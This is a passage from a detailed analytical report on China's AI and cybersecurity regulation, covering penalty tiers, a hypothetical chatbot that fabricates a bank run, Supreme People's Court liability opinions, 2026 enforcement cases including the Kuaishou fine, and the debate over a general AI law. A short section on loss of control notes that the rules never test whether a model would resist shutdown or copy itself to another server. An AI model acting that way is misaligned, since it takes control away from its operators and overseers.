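| Misusing personal information | Privacy law | No, but the privacy law's maximum is higher |
| Skipping the security assessment or filing | Fallback | No |
| Omitting a label from otherwise lawful content | Fallback | No |
| Having no complaints channel | Fallback | No |

The last three violations are not necessarily minor, because a suspension can cost a company more than a fine.

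Penalties for missing labels are less direct, because the labelling measures refer regulators to laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. Article 12 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to label their output, so a provider that does not can face the fallback penalties in Article 21. It is less clear what penalty a social network would face for failing to check metadata, because Article 21 covers only providers of generative AI services.

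Breaching the mandatory labelling standard does not directly trigger the raised fines either. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, but the penalties in Article 62 for breaching Article 24 do not cover a missing label.

An unlabelled video can lead to a large fine if its content is illegal. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law concerns information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. The labelling measures are neither, so a missing label does not turn a harmless cartoon into prohibited information. A fake video of a burning chemical plant might be prohibited, with or without a label, as false information that disrupts social order.

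The link is more direct where the law sets a duty and leaves only the details to lower-ranking rules, as Article 27 does for incident reports. Since 1 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration's incident reporting measures have set the deadlines. According to Inside Privacy, an operator has four hours from discovery to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak affecting at least one million people or a direct loss of more than RMB 5 million. A full report must follow within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. An AI company that misses these deadlines risks a fine under Article 61 of the law itself.

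The deep synthesis provisions contain no fallback penalties. Article 22 refers regulators to other laws and administrative regulations. But if inspectors find a larger security risk, they can ask the company under Article 21 to suspend new registrations, information updates or other services.

Both the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology can use these rules. CAICT reports that the ministry published a list of its enforcement powers in July 2025. The list includes separate penalties for generative AI providers that neglect their responsibility for security and for those that fail to manage the security of their training data. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports that local regulators penalised four providers for violating both the rules and the law.

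### A chatbot that invents a bank run

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. A user asks a public chatbot whether a local bank is in trouble, and the model invents a story about customers withdrawing their savings. The user posts the answer on the chatbot's public feed. Other users complain to the chatbot's operator, which does nothing, and the story spreads.

Article 4 of the Generative AI Measures prohibits false and harmful information, and Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of its AI's answers. A prohibited answer does not automatically bring the raised fines, because Article 71 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, leaves penalties for "publishing or transmitting" prohibited information to other laws and administrative regulations. If none of them covers an answer that the company never intended to be false, the fallback penalties apply.

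Once the complaints arrive, the company can hardly claim it has not discovered the problem. Article 14 of the Measures then requires it to remove the story, stop the model from generating it and report the matter. Because a user posted the answer on the feed, Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law probably applies too. If the company fails to act, it can be fined under Article 69, up to RMB 10 million if the effects are exceptionally severe.

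The case would be weaker without the public feed. If the chatbot had given the same answer to thousands of people in private conversations, the company would still have broken Article 14 of the Measures by failing to stop the answers. But Article 49 of the law would be hard to apply, because no user would have published anything. A regulator could instead issue a removal order under Article 52, and the company could face the same fines if it ignored the order.

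Even after the post is deleted, the model could invent the story again for the next user, so the Measures require the company to correct the model through further training. The Cybersecurity Law refers to stopping transmission and to measures "such as deletion", but not to retraining. A company that deletes every copy but leaves the model unchanged could reasonably argue that it has complied with the law, though not with the Measures.

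### Newer rules and drafts

Regulators have continued to write rules for particular uses of AI. CAICT describes three documents from the months around the amendment.

| Document | Date | Issued by | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on AI ethics management services | August 2025 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Draft for comment |
| Guidelines on large AI models in government | October 2025 | Central cyberspace office and National Development and Reform Commission | Issued as policy guidelines |
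| Interim measures on human-like interactive AI services | December 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Draft for comment |

The ethics draft covers universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI. It sets out ordinary, simplified and emergency review procedures, and lists AI activities that need a second review by outside experts. Its subject matches the promise in Article 20, the AI clause, to improve ethical norms. But the ministry published it two months before the legislature adopted that clause, and CAICT presents it as a way to carry out China's existing policy on science ethics.

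The government guidelines cover how public bodies should choose uses for large models and how they should deploy and manage the models. CAICT calls them China's first published policy document specifically on large models in government. They do not add to the duties of commercial chatbot providers.

The December draft covers AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. It is the only one of the three documents to appear after Article 20 was adopted. CAICT says the draft aims to promote the healthy development and standardised use of these services. This resembles the wording of Article 20, but it does not show that the clause prompted the draft, because Chinese regulators had already used almost the same phrase in Article 1 of the Generative AI Measures in 2023. CAICT does not connect any of the three documents to Article 20.

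### Risk monitoring and loss of control

The departmental rules suggest what the "risk monitoring and assessment" in Article 20 could cover. Most of their checks are for illegal content, misuse of personal information, discrimination, fraud and threats to national security. The incident reporting measures add leaks, attacks and economic losses.

None of the three main sets of AI rules deals with a system that escapes its operator's control. The deep synthesis provisions require "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, but this requirement appears in a list of management duties such as user registration and fraud prevention. A developer could meet every duty in these rules without testing whether its model would resist shutdown or copy itself to another server.

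Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. The second version of the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

In April 2025, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). At the 2026 World AI Conference, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly China must improve its measures against loss of control, as the court's newspaper reports in *以人为本智能向善* (2026).

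### The Supreme People's Court on civil liability

Fines go to the state and do not compensate anyone. Article 75 of the Cybersecurity Law provides for civil liability but leaves the details to other laws. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how judges should decide AI disputes. The opinions' 24 articles draw on the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Copyright Law, the privacy law and the Civil Procedure Law. The court noted that China had no dedicated AI law and said it aimed to make full use of existing ones.

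The opinions guide judges and do not create legislation. A member of the court's adjudication committee calls them a "normative document" in *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), an account of their drafting published in the court's newspaper.

Under the opinions, a company is liable for harm done with AI only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, defends this rule in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. He says it spares companies constant liability, which would discourage innovation. The drawback is that a person defamed by a chatbot may have to show what the company did wrong.

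For false or harmful output, the court adapted the notice rule that the Civil Code applies to online platforms. If a chatbot's answer violates someone's right to reputation, privacy or a similar right, that person can notify the provider. A provider that does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, is liable for the resulting harm. A user who deliberately tricked the model into producing the content is liable. The provider can be liable too if it ignores a notice and fails, for example, to block the prompts involved.

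This approach does not fit well with Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures, which treats the provider as the producer of an answer. The court's notice rule treats the provider more like a website that hosts other people's posts. The drafters justified the comparison by saying that harm from generative AI closely resembles traditional online infringement. The comparison works well when a user tricks a model into insulting a neighbour, but it is less convincing when the model invents a criminal record in reply to an innocent question, because only the provider could have prevented that answer.

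The two approaches serve different purposes and can still work together. In the bank example, the bank could notify the company and sue if it left the story online. The notice would also help a regulator prove that the company had discovered prohibited information, which matters for a fine under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law.

Lawsuits are often too slow to stop a fake from spreading. Article 8 of the opinions explains how victims can ask a court for an injunction before the damage becomes irreparable. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) gives the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image. The court can order the user to stop and the platform or the AI provider to act.

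The opinions also cover the use of a person's likeness or voice. Creating and using a recognisable digital double of someone without consent violates that person's rights, and so does training a model on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. The committee asked the drafters to add protection for the dead because some services use AI to "revive" them.

Courts will generally not find a violation when developers train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, provided the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. Uses with a major effect on a person's rights still need consent. Under Article 6, judges are to consider whether the model needs the information, how sensitive it is and what use the person could have expected when making it public.

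Developers who release code modules free of charge under an open-source licence can also avoid liability if they have publicly explained what the modules do and their security risks.

In copyright cases, a company cannot escape liability just because AI produced the infringing work. The rights holder must first offer evidence that the system generated the work and that it is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about the model's training data, training process and operation. Li Jian, a judge who heads the court's intellectual property division, said developers must provide this evidence because outsiders cannot obtain it.

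The court left open whether AI-generated works can have copyright and whether developers may train models on protected works without permission, two of the largest copyright questions. Li said opinions had differed widely during drafting. For now, the court plans to guide judges on such questions through reference cases and answers to lower courts' queries.

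## Enforcement during 2026

Judging by the cases they published, Chinese authorities used the Cybersecurity Law in 2026 mainly against companies that had neglected basic security, for example by keeping weak passwords. Beijing's internet regulator imposed by far the largest fine in February, when it fined the short-video platform Kuaishou RMB 119.1 million (about US$17 million), almost twelve times the law's highest fixed fine. The published cases also include AI companies, but when the Cyberspace Administration publicised penalties against two of them in September, it cited the AI rules and not the Cybersecurity Law.

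### Incident reports and police inspections

Authorities can learn of a security failure from the company's own report or from an inspection. New reporting rules took effect two months before the amended law, and new inspection rules took effect nine months after it.

According to Inside Privacy, the Cyberspace Administration's incident reporting measures sort incidents into four levels of severity, and their four-hour reporting deadline applies to incidents rated "relatively major" or higher. If a chatbot company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has copied the personal information of 1.2 million users, it must send a preliminary report by 1 p.m. that day, a full report by Thursday, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

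The measures cover operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through networks there. Inside Privacy infers that a breach abroad may fall outside the measures even if it exposes Chinese users' data. A company and the people responsible risk penalties if it reports late, leaves out facts or gives false information. Prompt and open reporting can reduce or prevent the penalties.

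The rules on police inspections changed later. On 7 August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security issued Decree No. 176, which took effect on 1 October and replaced inspection rules from 2018. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that the old rules focused on internet services, while the new ones also cover how companies process data, handle personal information and send data abroad. The police can now inspect:

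- internet service providers and providers of public internet access
- companies that develop or operate networks, including critical infrastructure operators
- software vendors
- organisations that process data or handle personal information

Article 7 of the decree lists 11 areas for inspection, including a company's inventory of its systems, its classification of data, the safety of its algorithms and its logs of international users. Companies must also be able to help the police with national security, counter-terrorism and criminal investigations, for example by tracing data across borders.

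City-level police can test systems remotely, except those in critical infrastructure. They can scan for vulnerabilities, attempt break-ins to find weak points, and audit algorithms. They may hire security firms for this work, subject to background checks and confidentiality rules. For systems at level 3 or above in the ranked protection scheme, the police are to reuse the results of other ministries' inspections from the same year.

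The inspection of algorithms matters most to AI companies, but ChinaTechNews does not specify its scope. If the Chinese term is *anquan*, which means both "security" and "safety", the police could check whether attackers can tamper with a model, whether the model gives dangerous answers, or both.

The decree is a departmental rule and cannot create large fines, so inspectors who find a fault in an algorithm would still need a law that penalises it. If the fault breaches the security duties in Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, they can impose the fines in Article 61. If a model merely gives poor advice, they would struggle to find a matching penalty in that law.

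### The internet regulator's ten cases

On 15 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published ten cases from around the country in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). The table leaves out correction orders, which every company except the one in Sichuan received. "Network data regulations" means the State Council's Regulations on Network Data Security Management.

| Company | Failure | Laws and rules cited | Penalty |
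|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai electronics company | Ignored a weak administrator password from 2020 until attackers planted malicious code on its website in April 2026 | Cybersecurity Law | Fine |
| Beijing app operator | Did not notice that an employee had put a malicious program in an app with about 350,000 users | Cybersecurity Law | Fine |
| Anhui data company | Used software that allowed access without authorisation; intruders stole more than 2,400 internal documents | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, network data regulations | Warning; fines for the company and the manager responsible |
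| Henan hospital | Left patient records at risk after an order to fix its systems | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, network data regulations | Warning; fines for the hospital and the manager responsible |
| Guangdong software company | Made a device that exposed vehicle data without a login and sent personal information unencrypted | Cybersecurity Law, privacy law, network data regulations | Warning |
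| Zhejiang exercise app | Demanded location, telephone and storage access before users could record a run | Privacy law, network data regulations | Warning |
| Chongqing property company | Collected more than 5,000 face records without separate consent | Privacy law, network data regulations | Warning and fine |
| Shanghai technology company | Collected too much user data and sent it abroad without a security assessment | Privacy law, rules on cross-border data flows | Fine |
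| Sichuan technology company | Offered an AI mini-program without labels or a proper security assessment | Deep synthesis provisions, labelling measures, security assessment provisions | Removal of the mini-program |
| Jiangsu technology company | Resold access to AI models without a security assessment | Generative AI Measures, security assessment provisions | Warning |

The regulator withheld the companies' names and the amounts of the fines. It also cited laws without article numbers, so readers cannot tell directly which penalty tier it applied.

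Because officials fined their managers, the two organisations in Anhui and Henan probably paid at least RMB 50,000 each, unless officials granted leniency. Under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials can fine individuals only if the operator refused to correct the failure or the failure did harm, and the minimum fine for an ordinary operator is then RMB 50,000. The Data Security Law allows fines on individuals for a first failure, but its minimum fine for a company is also RMB 50,000.

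The Henan case also shows how little a correction order can achieve. Officials had found a weak password that gave access to patients' records and told the hospital to overhaul its security. When they returned, the licences for its firewall, intrusion prevention system and other security tools had expired, and the tools no longer worked. The hospital's computers still had 700 vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable.

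### A mini-program and a model reseller

The Sichuan company offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that opens inside the messaging service WeChat. The regulator found no visible labels on the generated content, including content that users exported. The files' metadata also lacked the required hidden label. The company had also not carried out the security assessment properly, and officials saw a risk of harmful content.

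The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. This was the only one of the ten cases in which it removed a product, and it did so without citing the Cybersecurity Law's new powers to close apps. It may instead have used Article 21 of the deep synthesis provisions, which lets officials have a service suspended when they find a larger security risk. The regulator did not say which provision it used, or whether the mini-program could return once the company added labels and completed an assessment.

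The Jiangsu company ran two websites as an "API relay station" (API中转站), the regulator's term for a site that passes a user's question to another company's model through a programming interface and returns the answer. The company connected several large models this way and offered chat and question answering without the required assessment. The local internet office gave it a warning, ordered it to correct the failure and told it to deal strictly with the staff responsible.

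In the Jiangsu case, the regulator treated the relay as a service that needed its own assessment. Resellers and other companies that train no model of their own apparently cannot rely on their suppliers' checks. The regulator did not name the models or say whether their developers had filed them with the authorities.

Neither company had met the assessment requirement, but only one lost its product. The missing labels may explain the harsher treatment in Sichuan, though two short summaries are not enough to establish that.

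Neither summary mentions the Cybersecurity Law or its AI clause, Article 20. The clause's absence is expected because it gives companies no duties to violate. Each list of rules in the notice ends with the word 等 ("and others"), so officials may also have relied on provisions they did not name. But they named the Cybersecurity Law in five of the other eight cases and would probably have named it in these two if it had been central.

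AI providers are not exempt from the law. Regulators in Chongqing penalised four of them under both the law and the AI rules.

### How the police used the law

In July 2026, police in the Jimei district of Xiamen held compliance reviews for technology managers at eight companies. The reviews focused on Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the amended law, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens National Sovereignty and Cyber Defenses Through Localized Inspections* (2026). Police raised problems including unpatched software, inactive firewalls and shared passwords. They told managers to separate internal networks from external ones, encrypt data, keep offline backups and maintain logs. The article reports no penalties.

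Police in Ningde, another city in Fujian province, did penalise a local company. According to 光明网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), published on 25 November, the company had poor security procedures, and unauthorised people could have reached its core equipment. The police cited Articles 23 and 61, gave the company a warning and set a deadline for improvements.

The amendment allowed the police to add a fine of up to RMB 50,000 for a first failure, but they chose not to. The company therefore received the same penalty as it would have under the old law. The Beijing police's penalty scale for the old law, for example, prescribed only a warning and a correction order if the failure had done no harm. If police forces continue to penalize first failures this way, the new fine will make little difference.

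光明网 also describes a Xiamen company that put a warehouse management system into use without completing its protections or assessing the risks. The police again gave only a warning, but this time under the Data Security Law. The choice of law could have mattered, because the Data Security Law allows a fine of up to RMB 500,000 for a first failure, ten times the maximum in Article 61.

The police used other laws against people who spread false stories made with AI. On 24 November the Ministry of Public Security published ten such cases, which Xinhua reported in *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026). One user generated a video of a glass bridge collapsing at the Zhangjiajie canyon while visitors fled, and another showed floodwater almost as high as the power lines at a Guangzhou night market. Others invented a norovirus outbreak, a factory making poisonous rice and a student whose university entrance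 exam paper had been swapped.

Police took criminal measures against three suspects, including the makers of the bridge and flood videos. In the other seven cases they imposed administrative penalties. The ministry's legal explanation quotes two laws:

- Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, on minor public order offences, allows up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to RMB 1,000 for spreading rumours that disturb public order.
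- Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies that seriously disrupt social order, and three to seven years if the consequences are serious.

The explanation does not mention the Cybersecurity Law. The ministry did not name the AI tools or report any action against their providers or the platforms that carried the videos. All ten cases concerned the people who made or posted the content.

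### The RMB 119.1 million fine on Kuaishou

Pornographic and violent videos began to appear in Kuaishou livestreams at around 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, according to The Standard's *China fines Kuaishou over 17 million for failure to curb offensive content*. Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut its livestreaming section. Kuaishou said it was the victim of an attack. A review by the security company Huorong describes an attack using AI-controlled groups of accounts, according to a summary by DoNews, a Chinese technology news site.

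The Beijing Cyberspace Administration announced a CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou on 6 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* notes that the Beijing agency acted under the guidance of the national regulator. The agency found that Kuaishou had neglected its security duties, had not promptly fixed vulnerabilities and other risks, and had not immediately stopped or removed illegal content from users. It also gave the company a warning and ordered it to correct the problems by a deadline. MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026) gives the legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law.

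The amount is hard to reconcile with the first of these laws. The attack happened ten days before the amendment took effect, and under the Administrative Penalty Law, authorities apply the rules in force at the time of the violation unless newer ones are more lenient. The old maximum for failing to remove prohibited content was RMB 500,000, and the fine was 238 times that. It also exceeded the new maximum of RMB 10 million.

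The rule against double fines protects a company only against two fines for the same violation, so the regulator may have counted many violations separately, for example one for each livestream. It would have needed at least 239 violations at RMB 500,000 each, or 12 at the new maximum. The law's other basis for very large fines, a multiple of illegal gains or of a purchase price, does not fit a failure to remove videos. *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026) reports that the regulator called the lapses severe and their impact seriously negative, but does not include a calculation of the fine.

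MLex's *China's record fine against Kuaishou raises questions over discretionary power* (2026) reports doubts about how the regulator used its discretion. The fine can be a record only in a narrow sense, because in July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion for 16 violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the privacy law (Inside Privacy, *China Imposes $1.2 Billion Fine for Data Violations*). The privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of revenue, which helps to explain the size of Didi's fine, whereas the regulator that fined Kuaishou cited no such law.

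The case is therefore poor evidence of how officials will apply the amended law's penalty tiers, but it does show that companies could have to pay more than RMB 10 million.

### Other fines with known amounts

The few other amounts on record for 2026 come from other laws.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kuaishou's e-commerce subsidiary | E-commerce law | 26.7 million |
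| February | Kuaishou | Cybersecurity Law | 119.1 million |
| April | Zhejiang technology company | Data Security Law | 50,000 |
| June | Online travel platform in Shanghai | Privacy law | 10 million |

Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, explains that the Shanghai regulator imposed the June fine under the privacy law. The platform had obtained approval to send certain personal information abroad but had not kept to its terms. The fine is easy to mistake for a use of the Cybersecurity Law's top tier because the amount is the same.

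It is unclear whether any authority has used the RMB 10 million tier of the Cybersecurity Law itself. None of the published security failures described here disabled critical infrastructure, the example the law gives for that tier.

Penalties can be low even after data is stolen. In the Zhejiang case, Luo reports, hackers exploited a weak password and sent the company's data abroad, and the regulator fined the company RMB 50,000, the minimum under the Data Security Law.

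### What regulators choose to publish

The Cyberspace Administration evidently chose its ten "typical cases" (典型案例) to give an example of each kind of violation. Its introduction lists eight kinds, from altered web pages to unassessed AI services, and the cases cover all eight. Two of the ten concern AI rules, but given how the cases were chosen, this does not mean that a fifth of all enforcement does.

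Published cases are more useful as guidance. The Shanghai internet office released eight of its own on 16 January 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026) treats them as practical advice on how regulators interpret the law. A company that resells model access can learn from the Jiangsu case that officials expect an assessment, but not how often they check or how many similar companies they have left alone.

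The same limits make it hard to say whether enforcement has become tougher. Luo believes it has intensified and points to penalties for data transfers, apps and security breaches. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the police began a joint campaign on personal information, and later that month the Cyberspace Administration named 33 apps that broke the rules. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) says China is not intensifying enforcement in this field. It describes the campaign as the next stage in applying the privacy law, with routine checks of what companies actually do.

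Luo relies on individual cases rather than a count of penalties over several years, so the evidence shows that regulators are active but not that they have become more active. China Briefing's account of a shift towards routine checks fits the same cases equally well.

### Do higher maximum fines change what companies do?

The argument that the higher fines deter violations starts with the size of the increase. DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) points out that the maximum for content failures rose twentyfold. For a small company, a fine of several hundred thousand yuan can cost more than the security work the company put off. Managers also have more to lose personally, and the Anhui and Henan cases show that officials do fine them.

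Kuaishou's reaction gives this argument some support. On the day of the fine, the company said it had begun a full risk assessment of its safety infrastructure, emergency procedures and internal controls, according to MLex (2026). But the regulator had also ordered it to fix the problems, so it would have needed to do much of this work even without a fine. The fine was also far above the law's fixed maximum, so the reaction is weak evidence of what a fine of RMB 10 million would achieve.

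For a company as large as Kuaishou, RMB 10 million is a very small sum. DoNews puts Kuaishou's 2025 revenue at RMB 142.8 billion and its adjusted net profit at RMB 20.6 billion. The company therefore takes in RMB 10 million of revenue about every 37 minutes. Even the actual fine equalled 0.08% of the year's revenue, or about seven hours of sales. The 2022 draft's cap of 5% of turnover would have allowed a fine of roughly RMB 7 billion.

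Kuaishou's record also suggests that fines alone do not stop a large company from committing further violations. The February fine was its third penalty in six months, according to Caixin. Regulators had penalised it in September 2025 over its list of trending searches. Caixin's *China Fines Kuaishou Unit $3.8 Million for E-Commerce Violations* (2026) reports that in January the market regulator fined its e-commerce subsidiary for violations including inflated sales data and illegal wildlife sales. These penalties were for different failures, so they do not prove that Kuaishou ignored an earlier penalty.

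Kuaishou also kept its audience after the scandal, with 416.2 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 417 million a year later, according to Caixin and 京报网's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Its shares fell 2.4% on the day of the fine, but one day's movement is weak evidence of how worried investors were.

Direct instructions from regulators produced more visible results. In August, Kuaishou reported that it had acted against more than 2,900 livestream rooms and 695 accounts since July (杨, 2026, *快手通报：处置直播间2900余个、团播账号695个*). In October, it reported acting against more than 21,000 videos and 1,700 accounts with fake personas (Yicai, 2026, *快手封禁包装豪门身份、编造悲惨身世等相关账号*). Both times it was responding to a campaign by the central internet regulator. The February fine may have made Kuaishou more willing to cooperate, but the company's own figures don't show how much of its action was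 due to the fine rather than the campaigns.

Many of the smaller cases give another reason to doubt that higher fines will deter violations. The Shanghai electronics company kept a weak password for about six years, although changing it would have cost almost nothing and the old law already allowed a fine of up to RMB 100,000 if harm followed. A company that weighed the expense against the risk of a fine would have changed the password long before the amendment. Such neglect probably comes from inattention, so a higher maximum fine helps only if it makes managers pay attention.

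The chance of getting caught also matters. A 1% chance of a RMB 2 million fine costs a company RMB 20,000 on average, while a 10% chance of a RMB 500,000 fine costs it RMB 50,000. More frequent inspections can therefore deter violations more than a higher maximum fine. The remote testing in Decree No. 176 lets the police check many systems without visiting them.

Higher fines could discourage companies from reporting their own incidents. A company that discovers a leak nobody else has noticed now risks more by admitting it. The promise of leniency for prompt reports counters this only if companies see regulators keep it. There is no mention of a lower penalty for a company that reported itself in any of the ten cases from September.

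On this evidence, the higher maximum fines probably have some effect on smaller companies and individual managers, but little on the largest platforms, which have more reason to fear a suspension or the loss of an app. Police testing could eventually provide better evidence. If the ministry scanned similar groups of companies each year and published the share with serious flaws, outsiders could see whether security was improving. They would still have to separate the effects of the fines and the inspections.

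## The debate over a general AI law, 2023 to December 2026

The State Council put a draft AI law on its agenda in 2023, but Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no general AI law, meaning a single national statute on artificial intelligence. Such a law could impose duties on AI companies and set large fines for breaching them. The rules that the Cyberspace Administration cited when it penalised two AI companies in September 2026 set no fines of their own.

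### The AI law in the yearly plans

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative plan. The State Council's plan lists the bills it intends to send to the legislature, and the Standing Committee's plan lists the bills it intends to review. Both also keep a preparatory list of projects that are less urgent or less advanced.

| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
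|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI law on the preparatory list | No AI law among the new laws on the preparatory list |
| 2024 | Draft AI law on the preparatory list again | Projects on the "healthy development" of AI on the preparatory list |
| 2025 | No AI law, but a promise to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI | Same as 2024 |
| 2026 | A promise to speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI | Same as 2024 |

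The State Council (2023) released the first of these plans on 6 June 2023. The annex listed 17 bills for submission to the legislature, with a drafting department for each. The AI law was in a separate group of 34 bills that the government was only preparing to submit, with no drafters listed.

The State Council announced its next legislative plan on 9 May 2024 (*China to step up legislation for 2024*). The AI law was again a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024). The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the government would submit the draft that year, but a place on the preparatory list did not commit the government to doing so.

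Two bills that were on that list with the AI law in 2023, one on national parks and one on hazardous chemicals, had become law by the end of 2025. A third, on telecommunications, was still on the Standing Committee's preparatory list in 2026.

In its 2025 plan, dated 4 May, the State Council dropped the AI law from both the 16 bills for submission and the 25 in preparation. At the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, it said instead that it would advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The government marked the published text as abridged, so the full plan may contain more, but the new sentence suggests the change was deliberate.

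The Standing Committee was more cautious from the start. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists ten new laws among that year's preparatory projects, and none concerns AI. The committee's five-year plan of September 2023, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full, contains 130 projects but no AI law. It mentions AI only in a general clause that lets the committee schedule unlisted legislation to carry out Communist Party decisions, including those on the healthy development of AI. Five-year plans are not binding, and the committee can adjust them.

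The National People's Congress Standing Committee moved AI to the preparatory list in its annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024). It asked the relevant bodies to promptly research and draft legislation on the healthy development of AI, and said it would schedule a review depending on circumstances. It repeated the request in its plans for 2025 and 2026.

The phrase "legislation on the healthy development of AI" could mean one statute, several, or new articles in existing laws. The AI clause, Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, might qualify, because its stated aim includes the healthy development of AI. But the Standing Committee evidently considered the work unfinished, because it kept the item in its 2026 plan after adopting the clause.

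### Did the law stall?

The day after the legislature adopted the AI clause in October 2025, Caixin described it as part of a strategic shift away from a single, comprehensive AI law, which it said had stalled, and toward a more flexible framework. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, Zhang Yanlai, the law firm director in Zhejiang, thought adding AI provisions to existing laws was more practical because a comprehensive law was not yet ready.

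The State Council's plans support the first half of Caixin's account. The AI law was on the preparatory list for two years and was then dropped, and the first AI provision in a statute was an article in another law. The State Council gave no reason for the change in its 2025 plan. Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (March 2024) had already called the timetable uncertain because the legal issues were complex.

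There was less evidence that China had given up on a general law. The government still promised legislation on AI in 2025, without specifying its form, and the Standing Committee had not changed its position. "Stalled" was a fair description of the law in October 2025, but within seven months of Caixin's article, the State Council was again promising comprehensive legislation.

### Official statements in 2026

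Zhao Leji, chairman of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, delivered his work report to the Congress's annual session on 9 March 2026. He named dozens of laws that the committee planned to make or amend that year, but on AI he promised only to strengthen research on legislation.

According to an annex to the report, national deputies submitted five motions for an AI law at the previous year's session. The committee counted them among the proposals already included in its legislative plans, although those plans contained only legislation on AI, not an AI law by name.

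Three days later, Minister of Justice He Rong said the government would accelerate research on AI legislation to encourage innovation while guarding against risks, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The work on AI was still at an early stage. The government planned to introduce regulations on airspace management that year, but it promised only faster research on AI legislation.

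The State Council went further in its 2026 plan, published on 11 May. According to Legal Daily, it promised to improve AI governance and accelerate "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) on the healthy development of AI. The plan also called for faster work on separate legislation for the elements common to AI systems and for their most important uses. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists the common elements as data, computing power, algorithms, data property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security.

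Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng used similar words at a press conference that month but still referred to research, saying the government would speed up "studying and advancing" comprehensive AI legislation, according to Huanqiu.

On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, revived the old name when it said it would speed up work on the "Artificial Intelligence Law" (《人工智能法》), according to the technology news site IT之家 (2026). On 23 October the Communist Party's central commission for cybersecurity and informatisation called for "basic legislation" (基础性立法) on AI in a five-year plan, 新京报 (2026) reported. The party commission grouped AI with telecommunications and cybercrime, but for driverless vehicles it called only for more research on legislation.

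On 3 November, the planning agency used the two adjectives together. Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, said China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, drawing on its experience of governing AI. Caixin reports that Wang also promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, along with safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's article gives no timetable or drafting body.

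These statements show growing official support for a general law but are weaker evidence of progress on a draft. The planning agency can press for a bill, but the State Council as a whole has to submit it and the legislature's Standing Committee has to schedule it. The Standing Committee had not moved AI off its preparatory list.

### The scholars' drafts

Legal scholars have published several complete drafts of a general AI law, while the official draft has remained unpublished. The scholars' drafts have no legal force, but they give legislators wording to borrow or reject.

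In August 2023, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model AI law, which DigiChina published in an English translation organised by Concordia AI. Seven law schools released their own draft on 16 March 2024. A month later, a group of legal institutes and universities published version 2.0 of the model law.

According to Akin Gump, the central mechanism of version 2.0 is a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a licence. Other activities would only need registration, to spare the industry excessive compliance costs.

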